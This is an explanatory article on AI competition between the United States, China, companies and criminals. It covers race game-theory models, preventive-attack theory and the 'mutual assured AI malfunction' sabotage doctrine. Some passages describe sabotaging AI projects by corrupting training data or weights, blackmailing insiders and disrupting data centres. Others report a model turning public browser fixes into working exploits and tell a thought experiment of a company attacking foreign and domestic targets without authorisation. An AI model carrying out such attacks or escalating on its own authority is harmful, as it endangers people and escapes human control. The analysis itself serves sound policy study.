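# Conflict over artificial intelligence between states, companies and criminals, and the prospect of an "AI war"

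## Who is competing, for what, and what "AI war" can mean

The United States and China are the main rivals in a worldwide competition over artificial intelligence (AI). Governments expect military and economic power from AI, companies and their investors expect profit, and criminals use it to break into computers and defraud people. No great powers have gone to war over AI, but since the mid-2010s researchers and officials have worried that the rivalry could lead to sabotage, large-scale cyberattacks or armed conflict. By September 2026, when the Chinese president Xi Jinping went to Washington, the worry had reached heads of state. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reported that some observers compared the summit to a Cold War meeting during the nuclear arms race, and that expectations of a serious accord were low.

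### The competitors

The main competitors are the companies that train frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and their Chinese rivals include Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. A company wants to be ahead because a lead lets it charge more. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and their valuations depended on frontier AI staying scarce, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Chinese companies undercut that scarcity by charging less, and many of them release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. When Moonshot launched its Kimi K3 model that month, Raffi Krikorian, the technology chief of the browser maker Mozilla, said that American labs were "clearly worried", since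 their chief executives would hardly lobby Washington against open-weight models otherwise, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). This is an outsider's guess at their motives, but such lobbying can turn a dispute over prices into one between governments.

The interests of chipmakers and investors do not always match those of the AI companies. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, is expanding its family of open models in the hope that customisable AI will sell more chips, so it stands to gain from the openness that threatens some of its largest customers. Axios also noted that AI spending accounts for an outsized share of American economic growth. This gives the government a reason to treat the fortunes of a few companies as a national interest. Most chipmakers and investors would lose money in a war.

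Criminal groups want money, and they do not need the best model to get it. A cheap model that is some months old will do if it lowers the cost of a break-in. These groups profit from AI being dual-use, meaning that it is useful for peaceful purposes and also for attack, coercion or crime. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives an example from October 2026. Z.ai's GLM 5.3 model took security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. A defender needs much the same skill to check that a fix works. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) recounts that Moonshot measured its next model's ability to write working attacks and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights.

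States want military strength, economic growth and protection from one another. Volz and Metz wrote that both Washington and Beijing see AI as decisive for gaining the upper hand, though analysts disagree about whether China is racing for the most advanced systems. China's leaders are also concerned about control at home. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that "hostile forces" could use AI against the country's political and ideological security. According to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), Chen named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as examples of AI that makes it easier to find security flaws and turn them into weapons.

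### What they compete for

The scarcest resource is compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. China struggles to get enough of it partly because it is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Epoch AI calculated that if the Chinese company Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its chip output would still be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

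Data centres show the same imbalance. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. According to Epoch AI, the world's largest AI data centre was already that size in August 2024, and the record has doubled every seven months since. The Horinger estimate draws partly on satellite images. Data centres are exposed because they are large and cannot move, and anyone with access to such images can find them.

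A trained model is much easier to take, because it is a file. A rival can steal the weights or train its own model on the first model's outputs, a technique called distillation. The United States accuses Chinese developers of "industrial-scale distillation". They have a motive, since Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reported that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies Minimax and Zhipu AI together. Distillation and skilled researchers are the obvious ways for a company that can't match that spending to catch up, so researchers are worth competing for too.

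The last prize is early access to a new ability. The Firefox attacks work only after a fix is published and before it reaches people's machines. A lead in AI creates a similar period of advantage, but it can last for months, and the defenders may not know it has begun.

### How far ahead the United States was in late 2026

Most estimates for 2026 put the American lead over China between two and eight months. Epoch AI has the longest record for earlier years, though it stops around the end of 2025. On its index of general capability, every frontier model since 2023 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro and placed it about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026).

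Then the gap narrowed. In October the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro a score of 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the difference at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. New American models followed in November.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, though the model had not changed. The lag grows by a day every day until the next release, so a figure like "three months" depends a good deal on the date of measurement.

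The real lead may be larger, because the calculation covers only public models, and Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The lag also differs by ability, and hacking is the ability that matters most for several of the conflicts people fear. In July, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 performed "significantly below" the latest frontier models at hacking (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

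Armed forces usually take years to adopt a new technology, so a lead of a few months in AI would not by itself let anyone dictate terms to a rival. It could if AI sped up AI research so much that the leader kept widening its lead, and that possibility motivates much of the writing on AI and war.

### Three meanings of "AI war"

People use the phrase for conflicts that have little in common.

- A war *over* AI is one in which somebody fights to get AI, or to stop somebody else from having it. Bombing a rival's data centre to halt a training run would count, even if the pilots used nothing newer than 1990s equipment.
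- A war fought mainly *with* AI can be about anything, a border for instance. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, imagine fleets of tens of millions of drones with "red lines" written into their software. One border violation triggers an automatic reply, the reply crosses a deeper line on the other side, and leaders who want to stop it fear looking weak.
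- A war *set off by* AI begins with something that an AI system or its maker does, and which no government ordered.

One conflict could fit all three descriptions, but the distinction matters because the remedies differ. A treaty on drones, for example, would not stop an air raid on a chip factory.

The AI researcher Hugo de Garis was writing about a war over AI as early as 1989. In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, de Garis (1990) predicted that military powers would refuse to stop building intelligent machines in case the "other side" built smarter robot soldiers. He foresaw a conflict "on a planetary and military scale", though between ideologies rather than states. "Cosmists" would want to build machines far beyond human intelligence, and "Terras" would want to forbid it. In a later paper, *The Artilect War*, he put the death toll in the billions by extending a curve through the death tolls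 of the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars, which is a weak basis for any forecast.

Worry about military AI became common in the mid-2010s. In 2014 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro warned that an arms race in autonomous weapons was already under way, and in 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would become ruler of the world. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a project far enough ahead of its rivals might gain a decisive advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on all of them. Other writers have since built formal models of such a race.

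Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. A system that could replace a good lawyer, chemist and programmer would be well on the way to AGI. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, and de Garis's machines are an extreme case. If AGI can do AI research, it might lead to superintelligence quickly, and then a lead of three months could matter a great deal. Much of the case for fearing a war over AI depends on progress being that fast, which is disputed.

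### From competition to armed attack

Several steps lie between ordinary competition and war. The mildest is trade restriction. The United States uses export controls, which are legal limits on selling chips, chipmaking tools or materials abroad, to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. Theft of chips, model weights or trade secrets goes further, though people disagree about whether distilling a model without its owner's consent is theft. Next comes covert sabotage, such as introducing faults into a rival's training run or damaging its cooling equipment. Under one proposal, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), states would deter each other by threatening such sabotage. Cyberattacks can also hit targets well outside the AI project, such as banks, ministries or the power grid. The last step is armed attack with drones, missiles or bombs. Data centres came under attack in the 2026 Iran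 war.

Escalation is a move from one of these steps to a more violent or wider one. The steps don't have to happen in order, so a state could bomb a chip factory without first stealing chips.

Rivals can escalate even when neither wants a war. The usual explanation is the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less secure, so they respond in kind. Export controls are a fair example. The United States restricts chip exports partly to keep the chips from China's armed forces. China's leaders call for faster AI development and technological self-reliance, which US officials see as a reason to tighten the controls. The explanation works only if both sides mainly want safety. If one wants dominance, reassuring it will not help.

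Fear of the future is a separate motive for war. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while a pre-emptive attack responds to an attack thought to be imminent. De Garis describes an early AI example of a preventive attack. The opponents of machine intelligence, whom he came to call "Terrans", reason that it will be too late to fight the machines once they exist, so they plan to strike first. The Cosmists understand this reasoning and arm themselves. It would be pre-emption if the Cosmists saw that the Terrans were about to attack and struck them the day before.

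All this assumes that people know whom they are fighting, but establishing who carried out a cyberattack, known as attribution, is often slow. In 2018, malicious software that disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea contained false clues pointing to North Korea. The United States charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack more than two years later. A government that retaliated in the first week might have hit the wrong country.

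### A thought experiment: the robotics company

Critch and Tsimerman wrote their taxonomy for people who ask how AI could kill everyone. They present its stories as possibilities to avoid and make no claim about how likely they are. One invented story shows how a war could start without any government choosing it, though each step depends on an assumption being true.

1. By 2029 private companies own robots that mine, manufacture and build more robots. This needs machines that can do almost any human job. The story also has AI companies automating most of their own research in 2025, which did not happen, but nothing later in the plot hangs on the year.
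2. Legislatures split along party lines over these companies and pass no laws. Employees who trust the government resign, and those who stay become more loyal to the company than to the country. For this, the deadlock has to last for years while something like private armies grows up in plain view.
3. Spy drones from an authoritarian state enter one company's site, apparently to steal trade secrets, and the company destroys them. The foreign state must be willing to send drones where hackers would be cheaper, and the company must know whose drones they are.
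4. Without permission, the company attacks drone facilities in the foreign country. It needs weapons with that reach and staff who will not refuse. The resignations make the second condition easier to believe.
5. The company's own government is outraged and sends in law enforcement. Here the plot depends on something it leaves out, a reply from the country that has just been attacked. Retaliation could easily push the company and its government back onto the same side.
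6. The executives, afraid for their lives and freedom, launch a covert cyberattack on their own government, to distract it and make it readier to fight the foreign adversary. They have to believe that attribution will fail.
7. Attribution succeeds, and the government responds with military force. Robotics companies around the world see a terrifying precedent, and many end up in armed conflict with their own governments. Business rivals would have to risk destruction over what happened to a competitor.

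The original goes on to a biological weapon and the death of most people. Even without that ending, it depends on all seven turns happening. If each had an even chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have less than one chance in a hundred. That figure is only an illustration and covers a single path. Another route to the same war might need fewer coincidences.

An unauthorised counterattack, for example, could happen without robot armies. A present-day AI company could discover foreign hackers in its network and break into their servers to delete what they took. If officials in the foreign country traced the intrusion to a company that holds defence contracts, they would have to decide, perhaps within hours, whether the company's government had ordered it.

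## Game-theory models of a race

Researchers have used game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to ask when rivals in AI would race and when they would hold back. Each model has players, such as two governments or five companies, and a list of actions each can take. Payoffs are numbers for how much each player values each combination of actions. A combination is a Nash equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only its own action. Such an outcome is stable, but it can be bad for every player.

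The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it in 1950 at RAND, an American research organisation. Police question two suspects separately, and each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. They therefore betray each other, although both would have been better off if both had stayed silent. Many people who think an AI race is inevitable have something like this in mind.

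### A worked example

Suppose two states can each hold back or race. For illustration, say each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each state does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (5 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0), yet both do worse if they race than if they both hold back.

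Now suppose that any racing, by either state, brings a disaster with probability *q*. The disaster wipes out whatever the states had won and costs each of them 10. One state's average payoffs are then:

| Chance of disaster | Both hold back | It races alone | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 3 | 3.5 | −1 | −0.1 |
| 20% | 3 | 2 | −2 | −1.2 |

Racing alone yields 5 − 15*q*, which drops below 3 once *q* passes about 13 percent. Above that level, a state that expects its rival to hold back will hold back too. But a state that expects its rival to race still does better by racing, because the danger exists either way and by holding back it would only give up the prize. So there are two equilibria, one where both states race and one where both hold back, and which one they end up in depends on whether they trust each other to hold back.

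The more likely disaster is, the less a state needs to trust its rival before holding back itself. At a 15 percent chance of disaster, a state should hold back only if it is at least 77 percent sure that its rival will. The required confidence falls to 44 percent when the chance of disaster is 20 percent, and to 8 percent when it is 50 percent. If the chance of disaster is below 13 percent, even a state certain of its rival's restraint would race.

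A game with these two equilibria is called a trust dilemma, or a stag hunt, after hunters who must cooperate to catch a stag but can each catch a rabbit alone. Boris Babic and Brian Wong argued in Fortune (2026) that global AI competition looks more like a stag hunt than a race.

### Two countries and one AGI

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, worked out the general conditions that separate the two games. In their RAND model, two countries simultaneously choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. AGI is certain to arrive, and the country that gets it first receives *A* while the other receives *B*. Countries moving at the same pace have equal chances of being first, but a baseline country facing an accelerating one has a probability *x* of less than half. If either country accelerates,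 both lose *c*, which covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, and a trust dilemma when it is smaller. The left-hand side is what a country gains by accelerating alone. If coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a lone accelerator wins 70 percent of the time, accelerating adds 20 percentage points to the chance of winning an extra 80, a gain of 16. Joint restraint is then stable if the shared cost is above 16. If the benefits of AGI spread widely enough that second place is worth 60, a cost above 8 is enough. Someone who expects AGI to bring a decisive advantage would value second place at close to zero, which makes restraint harder.

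All this treats the race as one decision, whereas governments and companies revise their plans constantly. Game theorists have long known that repetition can help. If players meet again and again with no known last round, each can punish cheating later, and the threat may keep both honest. Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI complicates this, because its arrival ends the game. They therefore add a probability *p* that a round passes without AGI, along with interim returns, the ordinary profits from AI in the meantime. If each country commits itself to one pace until AGI arrives, joint restraint is stable when

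((1 − *p*) / *p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*

where *C* is a country's interim return when both hold back and *F* is its return when it accelerates alone. Take the numbers above with a shared cost of 10, so that the temptation exceeds the cost by 6. When AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, restraint has to earn only about 0.7 more per round than accelerating alone. When the chance is 50 percent, it has to earn 6 more. In a prisoner's dilemma, then, cooperation gets harder as AGI gets closer.

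The requirement is hard to meet, since a company or country that speeds up will often also earn more in the meantime. The threat of punishment can also keep both sides from speeding up. Under a "grim trigger" strategy, both hold back until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. If AGI is distant enough, this works whenever joint restraint earns more in the meantime than joint acceleration, but each country must be able to tell when the other has cheated.

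### Teams that cut safety

An earlier model, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), treats caution as a matter of degree. Any number of teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety level, wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of succeeding and otherwise causes a disaster. The model also includes "enmity" between teams. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it doesn't mind who wins.

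The maximum capability matters because it determines how much a team can gain by cutting corners. If teams differ greatly in skill, dropping a few precautions rarely changes who wins. If skill hardly counts, the only equilibrium is to take no precautions at all. With capabilities ranging from 0 to 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
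|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk of disaster. Extra teams usually raise it, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race. With capabilities from 0 to 10 and an enmity of 1, going from two teams to five lowers the risk of disaster from 1.3 percent to 0.5 percent.

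Surprisingly, the danger increases when competitors know one another's capabilities. The leader then has to cut safety just enough to make overtaking unattractive to the runner-up. At an enmity of 1, its safety level equals its lead, so a lead of 0.1 means a 90 percent chance of disaster, and a smaller lead means a higher chance. By this reasoning, China made the competition riskier by catching up during 2026, although nobody knows how to convert a gap in benchmark scores into the model's units.

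Secrecy about progress can get in the way of building trust between rivals, as Armstrong and colleagues noted. Their model also leaves out the need to check whether a rival has kept a promise, because teams choose only once. It therefore doesn't show that rivals should keep their progress secret. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) follows firms over time. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm would like to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If the firms can't observe each other well, the result is a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that the others will give up first.

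### Sabotage as a move

In both of these models, a state can win only by going faster. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, also lets the United States and China slow each other down through sabotage. In its model, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. Each state does better by sabotaging whether its rival cooperates or sabotages, so promises and goodwill don't change its best choice.

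Root then adds "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough in AGI might produce, repeated play, and the chance of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition makes the situation less stable. Repetition has a worse effect here than in the model of Abraham and colleagues. It can make a race more or less stable, depending on what carries over between rounds. Players have a reason not to cheat if only the memory of cheating carries over, but they have more reason to cheat early if a lead won this year makes it easier to win next year.

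Only one of Root's additions favours cooperation. When the risks of misuse, loss of control and proliferation accumulate over time, the two states may come to prefer an agreement to stop AGI from spreading. So in Root's model too, restraint makes sense only when the danger is large. A separate literature examines whether a state would attack a rival's project.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

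Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the danger is large enough, at least for superintelligence, and that this follows from two beliefs that people who favour racing already hold. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and the second is that states are rational and want above all to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both for the sake of argument and draw three conclusions.

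- A rival that expects to be at the winner's mercy has reason to risk a war to stop the project.
- A decisive advantage requires a very sudden jump in ability, which leaves little time to learn how to control the system. A machine able to defeat every army would also be the worst possible one to lose control of.
- Even under control, the system would give a handful of people power over their own country, and American democracy might not survive an American victory.

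If all this is right, winning the race is worth much less than its advocates suppose. Katzke and Futerman give each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival 0. (Their printed table, read in the usual order, swaps the 2 and the 0, but the text is clear.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival doing the same is greater than one in nine. Verification could therefore be far from perfect and still give a state enough confidence to hold back.

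The argument works well against anyone who fully holds both beliefs. It is weaker against someone who thinks the advantage would be large but not decisive, because the advantage would still be worth having and the dangers would be smaller. The trust dilemma also doesn't guarantee restraint. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it races, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it races. For it to hold back instead, the chance of China building one would have to fall below 10 percent.

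Advocates of racing doubt that an agreement could do this. Katzke and Futerman trace the doubt partly to an assumption that an agreement would need extremely reliable verification and that nobody could provide it. They reply that a superintelligence project needs enormous data centres, which a rival can observe without inspectors. They concede that control would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or use much less compute. Another difficulty is that companies also build very large data centres for ordinary commercial AI, and satellite images can't show what the chips inside are training.

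*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a more pessimistic model, in which the rival will not stop. It compares the AGI race with a nuclear standoff. If a nuclear first strike has a 90 percent chance of disarming the enemy and failure costs the attacker 900, the prize must be worth at least 100 to justify attacking, leaving aside the cost of the strike itself. Doubling the cost of failure doubles the prize required, so more destructive weapons encourage caution. In the AGI race, waiting does not lower the chance of catastrophe, so the cost of catastrophe cancels out of the calculation and no longer encourages caution, however high it is.

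This is the same arithmetic as in the two right-hand columns of the first table, where racing always beats holding back. Katzke and Futerman would not dispute it, but they disagree about whether the rival can be induced to stop. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) calls mutual restraint the rational choice for each state. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) adds the condition that each side be confident enough that the other is also constrained, and proposes enforceable brakes instead of trust.

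### Where the payoffs come from

In these models, a large prize for coming first, a low shared risk and a rival who is hard to monitor all lead to racing. The models can't be used to estimate how likely those assumptions are to be true. Nobody has measured the chance that a hurried AGI project would end in disaster, and in the worked example, raising it from 10 percent to 20 percent changes which game the states are playing. People can therefore choose a plausible number that supports the view of racing they already hold.

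Most of the models also assume that both sides have the same beliefs, which is unrealistic. Suppose one government puts the chance of disaster at 5 percent and the other puts it at 30, and each knows the other's view. The less worried government races whatever the other does. The more worried one would have preferred restraint, but it races too because it knows the other will. An agreement may therefore depend on persuading the less worried government. Treating the players as equals is another simplification. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who were behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often than people who were ahead.

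### From two states to several companies

Abraham and colleagues model the race with two players, the states, because they assume that governments steer their countries' AI companies. But several companies are racing inside each country, and the results for two states apply to them only in part.

The incentive to race remains, and usually gets stronger, when there are more competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each devotes a larger share to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may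 as well try to win.

The effect of extra resources on the risk of a disaster also depends on the number of firms. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It makes a disaster less likely when the number of firms is below the critical number, because firms spend some of the resources on safety, and more likely when it is above. A limit on compute could therefore make a disaster more likely in an industry with only a few firms.

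Trust is harder to establish in a larger group. In the worked example with a 15 percent chance of disaster, a player had to be at least 77 percent sure that its rival would hold back before doing the same, so being 90 percent sure of a single rival is enough. With five rivals, each 90 percent likely to hold back and deciding independently, the chance that all of them hold back is only 59 percent. That is below the threshold, so everyone races if one racer is enough to create the danger and the payoffs stay the same.

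Companies can sometimes still slow down together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that continuously choose their speed, with a risk of disaster once the leader's AI passes a safety threshold. Firms that are level with each other both pause if they are only slightly past the threshold but race if they are far past it, so an agreement to pause is easier to reach early. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that one firm's commitment to caution can also slow its competitors if they believe it, but they have little reason to believe a promise that the firm can later drop.

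Companies also have a way out of the race that states lack, because a government can impose the same rule on all of them. This may be why some executives who are racing also ask for regulation. But an American law would not bind Moonshot, DeepSeek or other Chinese companies. If only American companies slowed down, the United States would be the cautious player facing a racer.

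## Theories of preventive attack and deterrence by sabotage

A government that can neither win an AI race nor trust its rival to slow down can still try to stop the rival by force. Political scientists had theories about that choice long before AI. These theories start from the puzzle of why states ever fight when war destroys part of what they are fighting over.

### Why states fight when a bargain would cost less

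In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight even though war is destructive. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. The stronger state has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. The stronger state can expect 50 from a war (60 minus 10) and the weaker one 30 (40 minus 10). Any peaceful division that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than fighting would.

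Fearon gave three reasons why rational leaders might still fail to agree on one.

- Leaders have private information about their own strength and resolve, and a reason to exaggerate both. If each side believes it would win 70 percent of the time, each expects 60 from a war, and no division of 100 can give both of them that much.
- States have commitment problems. No higher authority makes them keep their promises, so a promise is worth little if the state that made it will later gain by breaking it.
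- Some stakes are indivisible. Fearon found this the least convincing reason, because states can usually take turns or pay each other in some other way.

AI makes it harder for states to judge their relative strength. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that spies cannot count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its forces. Both sides could then go to war expecting to win.

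The commitment problem matters most for preventive attack, and it comes from sudden shifts in power. In the example, suppose a breakthrough will raise the stronger state's chance of winning to 90 percent next year. From then on it can expect 80 from a war and won't settle for less, so the weaker state can get at most 20. The weaker state can expect 30 if it fights today. The stronger state would willingly promise to go on accepting 70, but next year it would have no reason to keep its word. So the weaker state attacks now, unless the stronger one can concede enough today to make up for the weaker state's losses in later years.

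A smaller shift need not lead to war. If the stronger state's odds of winning rose only to 75 percent, it would settle for as little as 65, and the weaker state could still hope for 35. War becomes a danger when the shift is worth more than the total cost of the war, which is 20 in this example. Speed matters for the same reason. If the odds moved three points a year for a decade, the two states could adjust their bargain as they went along, but they couldn't if the odds moved 30 points in a few months. The first state to reach superintelligence might gain power that quickly. It could share the benefits, even if first place looks indivisible, but nobody can make it do so.

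Experts disagree about which problem is more dangerous. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND essay collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is the long, uncertain period before AGI, when states can easily misjudge each other, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks the speed is itself the danger, and that a state may feel it has to strike first if it believes its nuclear deterrent is about to fail. In Fearon's terms, Kreps worries about private information and Brundage about commitment. A fast race would shorten the period of uncertainty but make the shift in power more abrupt.

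Rendall and colleagues mention a more hopeful possibility, that AGI could help states monitor agreements and make binding promises. But states would be tempted to attack before they had AGI to help them.

### When an attack would look worthwhile

Wanting to stop a rival is not enough to make an attack sensible. A leader who weighs the matter coldly would attack only if

(chance that the attack works) × (chance that the rival's AI would otherwise bring ruin) × (loss from ruin) > (expected cost of attacking)

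The numbers below are invented and use an arbitrary scale on which ruin costs 100.

| Situation | Attack works | Rival's AI brings ruin | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate fear | 0.5 | 0.3 | 15 | 20 | No |
| Greater fear | 0.5 | 0.6 | 30 | 20 | Yes |
| Greater fear, resilient target | 0.2 | 0.6 | 12 | 20 | No |
| Greater fear, extra 15% risk of nuclear war | 0.5 | 0.6 | 30 | 35 | No |

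In the second row, the leader believes ruin is twice as likely as in the first, and that alone reverses the decision. The rival's actions and the attacker's weapons are unchanged. The tipping point is 0.4, and an alarming intelligence briefing or a persuasive adviser could push a leader past it. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, concludes that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than how close AGI actually is.

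The inequality usually makes attacking look better than it is. It treats success as permanent, but a rival can rebuild, and an attack that delays it by two years removes only the danger that would have arisen during those years. It also compares attacking with doing nothing, when a government could instead negotiate, steal the technology or try to catch up.

In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) developed a framework of the variables that make preventive war more or less tempting and applied it to three scenarios. They judge the probability of war to be low, but find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

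The second finding is surprising because most people expect the state losing the race to attack out of desperation. The inequality may explain it. A state that is behind has to act on a forecast about a technology that doesn't exist yet, against an opponent who may already be stronger. A state that has AGI knows what the technology can do, and may have new weapons that reduce its expected losses from an attack and make success more likely. So winning the race might not end the danger of war. However, the finding is Burdette and Demelash's judgement about political incentives, not a measured frequency, because the situation has never occurred.

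### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of attack could itself keep the peace, and that the United States and China are already close to such a standoff. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which either superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked.

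The argument is that if a state tried to build superintelligence, its rivals would fear that it might lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and dictate terms to everyone else. Both possibilities would give them reason to disable the project before it was finished, and a government that expected such sabotage would have little to gain from starting.

States could disable a project in several ways, which Hendrycks and colleagues arrange as a ladder.

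| Step | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reads the developers' messages and breaks into their phones to learn what they are building |
| Covert sabotage | Recruits or blackmails insiders, corrupts training data or weights, or makes chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Disrupts cooling or power supplies, or deletes code |
| Physical attack | Strikes a data centre or the power plant beside it |
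| Wider hostilities | Strikes many data centres, or threatens things that have nothing to do with AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the lower steps of escalation to be enough and call physical attacks "likely unnecessary". Training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so if a sabotaged model finished training but turned out mediocre, its developers could blame an ordinary bug.

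They don't expect the standoff to look after itself, and they list what would keep it stable:

- Each state makes clear which acts it would answer and how, so that nobody mistakes sabotage of an AI project for the opening of a general war.
- States improve their cyberweapons, so that they don't have to reach for missiles.
- Developers build large data centres far from cities.
- Governments keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes, whom threats might not deter.
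- Inspections distinguish a bid for superintelligence from a data centre that runs a chatbot. AI inspectors might eventually check code on site without revealing its secrets.
- Nobody tries to make its data centres invulnerable.

The last condition is modelled on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Hendrycks and colleagues see the standoff as temporary, meant to hold while states work out how to verify each other's projects.

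### Would the threat of sabotage deter anyone?

MAIM depends on governments being frightened enough to act. According to Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Hendrycks and colleagues forecast that great powers will fear for their survival, and infer that they will stop their rivals by force. Rendall and colleagues doubt the forecast because superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers with no experience of it may dismiss it as science fiction. Mueller adds that China's leaders might be content to come second. They could let American companies do the expensive early work, then steal the results and put them to better use. In that case, sabotage would only spoil what they hoped to copy.

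There is also disagreement about whether sabotage would do enough damage. Developers save copies of a model as it trains, so they can often go back to an earlier version and lose only days or weeks of progress. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that an attacker whose hacking fails can escalate to missiles, which the defender can do little to stop. They estimate that burying a huge data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and would bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

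But this answer removes much of MAIM's appeal, which was that sabotage would be cheap, quiet and unlikely to start a war. None of that is true of a missile strike on a nuclear-armed state. Rendall and colleagues cite Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's April 2025 post, *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, when they write that it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity".

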